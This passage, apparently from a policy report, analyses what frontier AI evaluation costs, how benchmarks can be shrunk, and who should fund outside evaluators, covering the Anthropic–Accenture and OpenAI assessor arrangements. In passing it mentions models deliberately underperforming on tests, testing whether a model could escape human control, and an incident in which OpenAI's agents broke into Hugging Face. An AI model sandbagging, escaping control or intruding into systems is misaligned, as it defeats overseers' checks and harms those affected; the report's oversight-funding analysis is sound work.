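The largest sums go to data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined total of about 7,340 billion Swedish kronor (a little over $720 billion) in 2026, according to figures in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that these four and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

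Evaluation spending is only loosely comparable to that number. Some of the money pays for power contracts and leases on future data centres, as Axios points out in *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers.

| Yearly amount | Size | $3.3 million as a share | $14.5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | about $720 billion | 0.0005% | 0.002% |
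| Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace | about $68 billion | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic's computing bill at its third-quarter pace | about $40 billion | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| What METR sought for one workstream in 2026 | about $5 million | 66% | 290% |

### The same bill from outside

The $14.5 million in the last row of the table is nearly as much as METR hoped to raise for all three of its main workstreams together.

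Universities are worse off. For a research group with a grant of $300,000 over three years, testing one model for $112,000 would use up more than a year's money before the group had paid any salaries. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each, which Hugging Face describes as the kind of study researchers might publish, costs more than $150,000. Even one of the more expensive runs of GAIA can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. According to Hugging Face, universities don't currently budget for evaluations as research compute, and a lab that can afford to adapt a small open model can no longer assume that it can afford the benchmarks people take seriously.

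Some costs are high for outside evaluators because they have to bid against much richer buyers. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios about the price of unpublished software flaws. Someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, and to buy the flaws for it he would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At the prices he gave, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million. When he raised this with a frontier AI company, it replied that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws.

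Hugging Face worries that if only frontier developers can pay for statistically reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, most evaluation will happen inside the companies that build the models, unless someone subsidises outside evaluators. This is a problem even though the sums are tiny by the industry's standards, because universities have to pay for evaluations from their own, much smaller budgets.

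### Where testing costs more than training

In some fields, evaluation is expensive even compared with training. The clearest example is The Well, a collection of 16 biology and physics datasets that researchers use to compare neural network architectures. An architecture must be trained before it can be tested, so the evaluation itself consists of training.

For each dataset, the researchers train the network five times, each with a different learning rate (the setting that controls how much the network changes at each step). Each run takes 12 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. At $2.50 an hour, a run costs $30, and all five cost $150 per dataset.

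| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 12 hours × $2.50 | $30 |
| Runs needed to evaluate one architecture | 16 datasets × 5 learning rates | 80 |
| Computing time for one architecture | 80 × 12 hours | 960 hours |
| Cost of evaluating one architecture | 960 × $2.50 | $2,400 |

The evaluation costs 80 times as much as one training run. But someone who wanted a working model for all 16 datasets would need at least 16 runs anyway, and the evaluation would cost only five times as much as those. The absolute cost is also low. A full comparison of four architectures costs about $9,600, roughly the price of one run of PaperBench.

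Evaluating a language model's checkpoints, or saved stages of training, can also cost more than the original training, as Perlitz and colleagues noted in work cited by Hugging Face. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 small models in its Pythia series so that others could study how abilities develop, which makes 2,464 checkpoints to test.

Evaluating a frontier model usually costs far less than training it, because each training run is so expensive and the evaluator usually gets a finished model. Evaluators do have to pay for training when they test whether an AI agent can do AI research, because the agent has to train models of its own. RE-Bench keeps the cost down by limiting each problem to eight hours on at most six H100s. Testing whether an agent could improve training at full scale would require far bigger experiments, which would be a significant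 expense for any organization.

### Which comparison answers which question

A developer's revenue and cash show whether it can afford evaluations, and at least the largest companies clearly can. At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than all but two companies outside banking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Paying the whole $14.5 million would have increased that loss by less than 3%.

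A developer also pays less than the list price to test its own model. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that average margin, tokens that sell for $100,000 cost Anthropic about $15,000 to produce. But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it may be testing with tokens it could have sold, in which case the cost is closer to $100,000. When computing is scarce, a developer can have a reason to skimp on evaluation even though it can easily afford the testing.

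A thorough evaluation takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue, because its price depends on the model and the tests rather than the developer's size. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Neither revenue nor training cost is much of a guide to how much society should spend on evaluation. A model that was cheap to train could still help someone carry out a serious attack, and an expensive one could be harmless. It is better to compare spending with the harm that testing might prevent. For example, if an accident would cost $10 billion, spending $14.5 million a year on testing is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by more than about 0.15 percentage points. However, both the size of the harm and the effect of testing on its probability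 are very hard to estimate. When evaluation costs a small share of what training does, more of it would be affordable but not necessarily useful.

An outside evaluator can spend only what it raises from donors, grants, customers or the state. An evaluator with $5 million can't run a $14.5 million programme, however small a share of the industry's spending that is. Someone would have to transfer money from the industry to evaluators. A charge of 0.04% on Anthropic's computing bill alone would roughly cover the programme.

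### What developers don't publish

The most important missing number is what developers spend on their own evaluations. Anthropic's accounts are unusually detailed for a frontier developer, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company treats computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and customers. Epoch's breakdown of spending at three AI companies has categories for research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, but no separate category for evaluation.

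If Anthropic used just 1% of its computing for training, research and internal use to test its models, the testing would have cost at least $59 million in the first half of 2026. Over a full year, that would be about $119 million, or eight times the $14.5 million budget. At 0.1%, it would be about $12 million a year, slightly less than that budget. No public information shows which share is closer to the truth.

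Anyone publishing a figure would also need to define what counts as evaluation. Developers test a model throughout training to see whether it's improving, and many benchmarks are used both to measure progress and to look for dangerous skills. A company could report a large evaluation budget by counting all of this testing, or a small one by counting only its pre-release safety tests.

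## Whether evaluation can be made cheap, or postponed until it is

An outside evaluator wouldn't need a developer's budget if it could make evaluations cheaper. Researchers have tried to save money by running fewer tasks and reusing each other's results. Since prices are falling, another option is to wait.

### Asking fewer questions

Question-and-answer benchmarks offer the biggest savings. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tests a model on thousands of short exercises in many subjects, and running it on one model could cost over $10,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) checked whether 37 models kept their places in the ranking when scored on random samples of HELM's examples. With a tenth of the examples, the ranking was nearly the same. With one in 400, the models still fell into the same small groups. Dropping whole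 subjects was much riskier than asking fewer questions in each. Even the full benchmark could not reliably tell the best model from the runner-up.

Perlitz and his colleagues turned this into a procedure called Flash-HELM, which starts a new model on the smallest of five samples. If the model ranks 30th there, and the sample is accurate to within four places, it can't be in the top 20 and testing stops. Otherwise it moves on to a larger sample, and a contender for first place ends up taking the whole benchmark. On seven models held out of the analysis, Flash-HELM gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with up to 200 times less compute.

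Most of that saving comes from measuring weak models less precisely. A frontier evaluator mostly tests models that are likely to rank near the top, where Flash-HELM saves the least.

A better choice of questions can save money on strong models too. Item response theory, a statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

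p = 1 / (1 + e^(β − αθ))

where β is the question's difficulty and α is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose α is 1 for three questions, and compare a weak model (θ = 0) with a strong one (θ = 2).

| Question | β | Weak model's chance | Strong model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 6 | 0.2% | 2% |

Both models nearly always pass the easy question and fail the hard one, so only the medium question helps much to tell them apart. Once an evaluator has estimated a model's ability, they can also use the formula to predict how the model would do on questions it wasn't given. On a benchmark with 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard questions like these, the strong model should get about 69 right and the weak one about 49.

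In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. They used the published results of several hundred models to estimate the properties of each question, allowing for several kinds of ability. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups of similar ones and kept one from each. They could estimate a new model's score on the full test from its answers to those 100 questions, to within about two percentage points on average and within four for nearly every model. With 100 random questions, the typical error would be about four points for a model that gets half of them right.

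The method also worked on models newer than those Polo and colleagues used to choose the questions. But they warn that the estimates could become inaccurate when capabilities rise rapidly, which is when evaluators most need them to be reliable.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to shrink Terminal-Bench and seven of HAL's benchmarks. The best method was simply to keep the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. In item response theory, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This product is 0.25 when half the agents pass and 0.09 when nine in ten do.

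The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. Hugging Face puts the reduction at 2- to 3.5-fold, compared with 100- to 200-fold for question-and-answer benchmarks. On the eighth, SciCode, only 4 of 65 tasks were in the right range, too few to rank agents reliably.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds rather than thousands, and each task takes a long run with many steps. The tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. On a scale where 1 means two tasks rank agents identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, the average pair scored 0.30 on Terminal-Bench and 0.03 on a web-browsing benchmark. Differences between scaffolds add further variation.

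The filter also has a start-up cost, because someone has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to get usable pass rates, and closer to 15 to get stable ones. Someone also has to rerun it after a big jump in capability.

If the filter worked on all nine HAL benchmarks, it would cut their cost from about $35,600 to between $10,200 and $17,800. Testing one model would still cost $86,000 to $94,000, down from $112,000, because most of the budget goes to PaperBench.

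Benchmarks that involve training models have hardly shrunk. Most of their cost is in the training runs, and Hugging Face knows of no general way to compress these. An evaluator can train for fewer hours or on fewer datasets, but then the benchmark measures something narrower. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural network designs, did the training in advance. It used over 100 years of chip time to build a table of results that other researchers could look up instead of training the networks themselves. This works for a fixed list of networks, but a new frontier model has no results to look up until someone tests it.

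### Rankings and upper limits

Most of these methods preserve the models' ranking better than their scores. With the best method for each of Ndzomga's benchmarks, the average correlation between the reduced and full rankings was at least 0.90, however different the new agents were from the old ones. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, fell to 0.65 when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and on the web-browsing benchmark it dropped below zero.

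The hardest tasks were the worst for ranking agents, since nearly every agent fails them. But an evaluator looking for a dangerous skill cares most about a success on a task that no earlier model could do. In Epoch AI's official run on the Erdős problems, only one of the five models solved anything, so no problem had a pass rate above 20%, and the filter would have removed all 68.

Compressing a benchmark can also make a model look better than it is. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) warns that a shortened benchmark may leave out the examples that reveal a model's limitations.

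Ndzomga accepts that the filter is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, but doubts that full benchmarks support such claims either. Many have faulty tasks or grading, and every score depends partly on the scaffold. These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they don't help a developer decide whether to release a model. A model's rank doesn't show whether it could carry out a serious attack.

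The same problem affects research on AI prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a capability scale from 64 benchmarks, then rebuilt it without six that may have been in newer models' training data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed, which roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of the paper's three statistical methods.

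### Sharing results

Hugging Face attributes part of the cost of evaluation to repetition. A developer pays to run a benchmark but publishes only a score, so an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each pay to run much of it again. If all four ran PaperBench in full, they would spend $38,000 in total. If the developer published the complete records of its run, the other three could spend their $28,500 on new tests.

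The EvalEval Coalition has designed a shared format for such records, called Every Eval Ever. It includes a standard way to describe each result, software that checks entries, and converters for the logs of common evaluation tools. Hugging Face reports that dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection.

Shared records could also make repeated runs affordable. If four groups each run an agent twice, together they have eight runs. But they can combine the results only if they all used the same set-up and recorded it in full, which evaluators often fail to do.

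According to Hugging Face, using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. Hugging Face gives no calculation, and the claim looks doubtful for HAL's benchmarks, since Ndzomga's filter alone can cut their cost by half or more. It is more plausible for PaperBench and for benchmarks that involve training models, where compression barely works. Evaluators can also both reuse results and compress benchmarks. Ndzomga could develop the filter only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish every agent's result on every task, which most benchmarks don't.

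Even when developers share logs, somebody has to pay for the first run. For a new model, that run informs the decision whether to release it, so sharing logs saves the least when time is shortest. Relying on a developer's logs also makes an audit less independent, because the developer chose which ones to share.

Published records can spoil a benchmark if the answers end up in the training data of later models. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for signs of this contamination, and six of them behaved differently for newer models. Contamination would explain this, but so might other differences between old and new models.

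### Waiting for prices to fall

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the cost of using AI models may not be a lasting burden, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so fast. If that's right, an evaluator who can't afford a test today may be able to afford it soon.

In his 2025 talk, Cottier estimated that the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score, such as GPT-4's on a set of PhD-level science questions, was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. He thought it unclear whether prices would keep falling so fast.

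Falling prices per token can overstate the savings, because newer models often use more tokens to get the same score. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens used and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

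Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI compared models, reasoning settings and token budgets to find the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given level has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a figure Zhu cites. A September 2026 Epoch AI newsletter gives the same figure and claims that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly.

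Zhu's own estimate of the decline is far lower. After adjusting for capability, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, whereas Emberson and Roodman follow the best deal available.

The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also included a result on the price per completed task, which is closer to what an evaluator pays. Zhu withdrew that result in November. The token counts all came from a single measurement that summer, so they can't show whether the price rose or fell. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

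Epoch AI's more extensive runs on the Erdős problems cost about $220,000. Depending on which estimate an evaluator uses, the same amount of work a year later would cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to almost as much.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Cost of a $220,000 test a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at a fixed score, fastest case | 900-fold | about $240 |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance | 13-fold | about $17,000 |
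| Tokens at a fixed score, slowest case | 9-fold | about $24,000 |
| Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | $22,000 to $44,000 |
| Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | about $132,000 |
| Tokens from models already on sale | 1.07-fold | about $205,000 |

The bottom row, also from Zhu, is the one that applies to an evaluator who wants to test GPT-6 Astra itself. Models already on sale barely get cheaper. Almost all the savings come from newer models that do the same work for less, so an evaluator who waits for lower prices ends up testing a different model.

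Waiting makes more sense for someone who wants to know about a capability and doesn't mind which model has it. But there is always a newer capability to test, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose a test of the newest models costs $220,000 this year and three times as much each year, while the cost of testing any fixed capability falls tenfold a year. Next year, an evaluator who keeps up pays $660,000, and one who always tests a year late pays $22,000, which is 30 times less. But the late evaluator's bill also triples every year, reaching $66,000 the year after. If frontier costs rose 18-fold a year instead, that second bill would be $396,000.

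Other costs fall more slowly than the price of tokens. If computing became ten times cheaper, the earlier estimate of about $6.3 million for a year's computing and staff would drop only to about $3.3 million, nearly all of it for staff. Benchmarks that involve training models require rented chips, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that hardware of a given performance gets only about 30% cheaper a year. Token prices may not keep falling. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

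### What a year's delay costs

Cottier argues against waiting for cheaper evaluations because using the capability gets cheaper for everyone else too. If prices fall tenfold each year, the $220,000 test costs $22,000 after a year. If one successful use of the capability costs $10,000 at first, few people outside companies and governments will pay for it. After a year it costs $1,000, and after two years $100, which many students could afford.

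An expensive test can therefore give early warning of what will soon be cheap. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a 20-fold larger token budget let the best models complete 14-hour tasks instead of two-hour ones. If the price of that performance falls tenfold a year, in about 16 months a hacker will be able to complete the 14-hour tasks for what the two-hour tasks cost today. An evaluator who had tested only the smaller budget would not foresee this.

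How much warning it gives depends on how fast prices fall. If one use costs C today, becomes widely affordable at a price P and gets r times cheaper every year, the number of years until then is

T = log(C / P) / log(r)

A cost that falls fivefold a year takes nearly three years to drop from $10,000 to $100. At tenfold a year the drop takes two years, and at 900-fold about eight months. If defenders need 18 months to prepare, evaluators have six months to discover the capability at the tenfold rate, but at the 900-fold rate even a test on the day of release would be too late.

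Capabilities also spread when other developers catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous capability spread with the same lag, an evaluator who waited a year to test for it would be doing so eight months after it became freely available. A developer can still add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

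Early testing has limits too. Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord that further training can enable a model to do tasks that its predecessors couldn't do at any budget. No amount of spending on today's model would reveal those skills, so evaluators have to test each new model again.

### Which tests can wait

Some delay is harmless, because nobody needed to prepare for a proof of an Erdős problem, for example. Less than two months after Astra's release, published solutions outnumbered those from Epoch AI's $220,000 test by more than three to one. Someone who had waited would have learned more about AI's mathematical ability, at someone else's expense. Comparisons of customer-service agents can usually wait too, and a reduced benchmark is often good enough for them because the buyer only needs a ranking.

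Effects on jobs are a harder case. They depend on widespread use, which requires a low price and then time for employers to reorganise their work. Testing a few months late probably still leaves time to respond, but testing two years late may not.

Cottier's argument is much stronger for hacking. Software companies need time to find and fix flaws, and their customers need time to install the fixes. Single attempts are already cheap, so price offers little protection. The case is less clear for biology. Cheaper tokens don't provide a laboratory or the skill to work in one, so a dangerous capability might spread more slowly than we would expect from its price. But the harm could be so large and so hard to reverse that counting on that delay would be reckless.

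For some capabilities, evaluators have to pay today's price, even if it is high, because they can't wait for it to fall. A government's hackers can afford a $220,000 search on the day a model comes out. The developer can use the model before release, so tests of whether it could escape human control have to begin while the developer is still training it or starting to use it internally.

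## The view that developers should pay their own evaluators

When a test can't wait for prices to fall, the model's developer is the obvious candidate to pay for it. The developer created the risk and earns money from the model, while much of the harm from an accident or an attack would fall on other people. Environmental lawyers call making whoever creates a risk pay for it the polluter-pays principle. Paying for tests also makes a developer consider how much testing its plans will require. At the earlier estimate of $484,000 to test one model with newer benchmarks included, a developer that releases ten such models a year would pay about $4.8 million, and one that releases two would pay a little under $1 million. If a charity or taxpayers paid instead, the developer's testing costs wouldn't rise with each release.

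Developers also have the money now, whereas a government has to pass a budget first and a charity has to find donors.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation, and one contract can cover access, confidentiality, schedule and fee. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, which helps show whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

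Companies in other industries already pay their own evaluators. American listed companies, for example, pay the firms that audit their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who attack a client's computer systems to find weaknesses.

Fairness and developers' wealth are reasons for developers to fund evaluations, but they support a compulsory levy on developers equally well. When a developer pays its evaluator directly, it also chooses the evaluator. The arguments for allowing that choice are based on access, speed and the example of financial auditing.

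### How developers already pay

Most of the money probably goes to in-house testing, which made up 68% of the evaluations in the 75 system cards, though no public accounts confirm this. Sometimes a developer runs an expensive test itself and brings in outsiders only to check the method. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a review costs far less than a second test, but the reviewers depend on the evidence the developer gives them.

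OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

Free use of its models is a cheap way for a developer to pay an evaluator, since tokens usually cost the developer far less than their list price. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, accepts free tokens from them. But an evaluator with free tokens still needs money for salaries.

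In return, an assessor may have to accept terms like those in the sample contract clauses that OpenAI published, which require written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The terms of the agreement, presumably including any fee, are confidential too. That is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships.

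Developers can also pay for new tests. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to apply for funding to build evaluations, as The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reports. It wanted tests for dangerous skills such as hacking and weapons development, better measures of advanced capabilities, and tools that would let experts who can't program write evaluations. It also hoped to run regular trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model helps people. Successful applicants would build a pilot version in a few weeks, and Anthropic would then expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. The builders could also distribute their tests to governments and other developers.

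Paying for a benchmark creates less of a conflict of interest than paying for an assessment of a particular model, because the author writes the benchmark before anyone knows how the funder's next model will score. Results on the same benchmark can also embarrass the funder's competitors. But the funder still decides which dangers are worth measuring.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the first one. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and safeguards and check whether the models behave as intended. They would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training and speak directly to Anthropic's staff.

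Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, nearly 14 times the $14.5 million programme. However, this is an expected investment in capacity, not the price of testing Anthropic's own models.

A market in evaluation can attract investors as well as fees. Accenture's $1 billion is far more than most evaluators could raise. The agreement is not exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture can justify the investment if it expects them to become paying customers. Rayan Krishnan's Vals AI, another commercial evaluator, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, according to CNBC (2026).

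The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by the "importance and urgency of this work", but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had taken the same position in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. For now, it plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. When it announced the Accenture contract, it was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits about pilot projects that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

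Accenture may have a larger financial interest in Anthropic than the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies had also announced a joint business group in December 2025, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture's evaluators found a serious problem with Claude, they could damage a product that their colleagues help clients adopt. However, a consultancy of that size could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a small evaluator could.

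On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean for embedded evaluators. The Straits Times quotes their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. On a plain reading, Accenture fails the condition about other business. But a specialist evaluator with no other ties to these companies could charge a developer an ordinary fee and still meet all three conditions.

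### The White House Accord and OpenAI's assessors

Later in September, President Trump presented AI companies with a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC, the accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a developer that ignores it breaks no law, and it lets each company choose its own evaluator.

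OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and it cites the accord as one reason, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators about nine weeks earlier, on the same day as Amodei. In the meantime, OpenAI published the subjects it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was time to fix problems before publication.

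In October, OpenAI also fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

OpenAI's agreements rely less on payment than Anthropic's with Accenture. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks.

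OpenAI still has much influence over the work. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

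Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof before it can publish the information. If OpenAI declines to provide the statement, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

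Goodfire is more like an ordinary supplier. Its researchers study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi compares this to contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Most criticism of the programme has been about OpenAI's control over the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what they investigate and sets different terms for each. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.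 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

These agreements weaken the argument that payment is needed for access, since OpenAI agreed to give METR and Transluce access without paying them. The agreements also weaken the case against payment, because a developer can restrict access, veto staff and delay publication whether or not it pays. Someone who defends auditee-pays could reasonably conclude that evaluators should accept payment and negotiate harder over the other terms.

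A fee could also pay for more staff. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, METR took no payment, and its team had two employees and a contractor. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. More people and more time on site might have helped, though OpenAI would have had to agree to both.

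### The threat of losing the contract

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". He also thinks they need financial independence, because an evaluator whose report looks bad for a company has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results protects the fee for the current report, but the developer still decides who gets the next contract.

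Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. If there is a 30% chance that the developer responds to a critical report by leaving as soon as it can, the evaluator's expected loss depends on how soon that is.

| Contract | Future fees at risk | Expected loss from a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can leave at any time | $20 million | $6 million |
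| Fixed five-year term, renewable for five more | $10 million | $3 million |
| Fixed five-year term, not renewable | none | none |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who want developers to pay their own evaluators also want fixed, non-renewable contracts. If the developer can neither dismiss the evaluator early nor renew the contract, it can't use future fees as a threat. But the evaluator may still want work from other developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and if they avoid evaluators known for harsh reports, a harsh report could lose the evaluator future work even under a single fixed term.

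Liability would instead penalise evaluators for lenient reports. If an evaluator that hides a problem has a 5% chance of later paying damages, those damages must exceed $120 million to outweigh an expected loss of $6 million. Many evaluators could not pay that much, and once a claim is large enough to bankrupt a small organisation, making it larger adds little deterrence. Too much liability could also drive careful evaluators out of the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

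Professional standards are another defence. The same report recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. OpenAI's agreements also include rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods, judging by the headings of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. This body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the auditor would then lose all its clients.

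AI evaluators don't yet have a profession of this kind. The AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary standard for working conditions, which Transluce will use to document its project, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards specify what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. This weakens the comparison with financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which relies heavily on that comparison, still calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit.

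Developers also have a reason to want a strict evaluator, since customers, investors and insurers gain nothing from a report they don't trust. But this incentive exists only if those readers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, which is hard when much of the evidence is confidential.

### Making the audit compulsory

If the law requires audits, a developer can't respond to an unwelcome report by giving them up altogether. The clearest example is Illinois' SB 315, which requires yearly compliance audits of large developers from 2028. The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it too, in which case the law makes developers pay for their own audits.

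The Illinois approach has some advantages over a voluntary promise. Competitors face the same expense, so a developer doesn't fall behind by paying for an audit, and the law exempts small developers, for whom the cost would be a much heavier burden. But even with yearly audits, a developer can still threaten to drop its evaluator if it can choose a different one the next year. The law also does little to fund capability evaluations, because the audits don't have to include them.

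Some lawmakers want the state to control who may act as an evaluator. In 2025 the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to check whether AI companies meet defined safety outcomes. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour.

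In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs). In September California's governor signed two bills that set up an IVO framework and a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

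Licensing evaluators doesn't determine who pays them, so developers could still do so. Licensing would help most if the licensing body reviewed evaluators' work and could shut down lenient ones, because an evaluator would then risk more by hiding a problem than by reporting it and losing a client.

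## The view that evaluators should live on donations and take no money from developers

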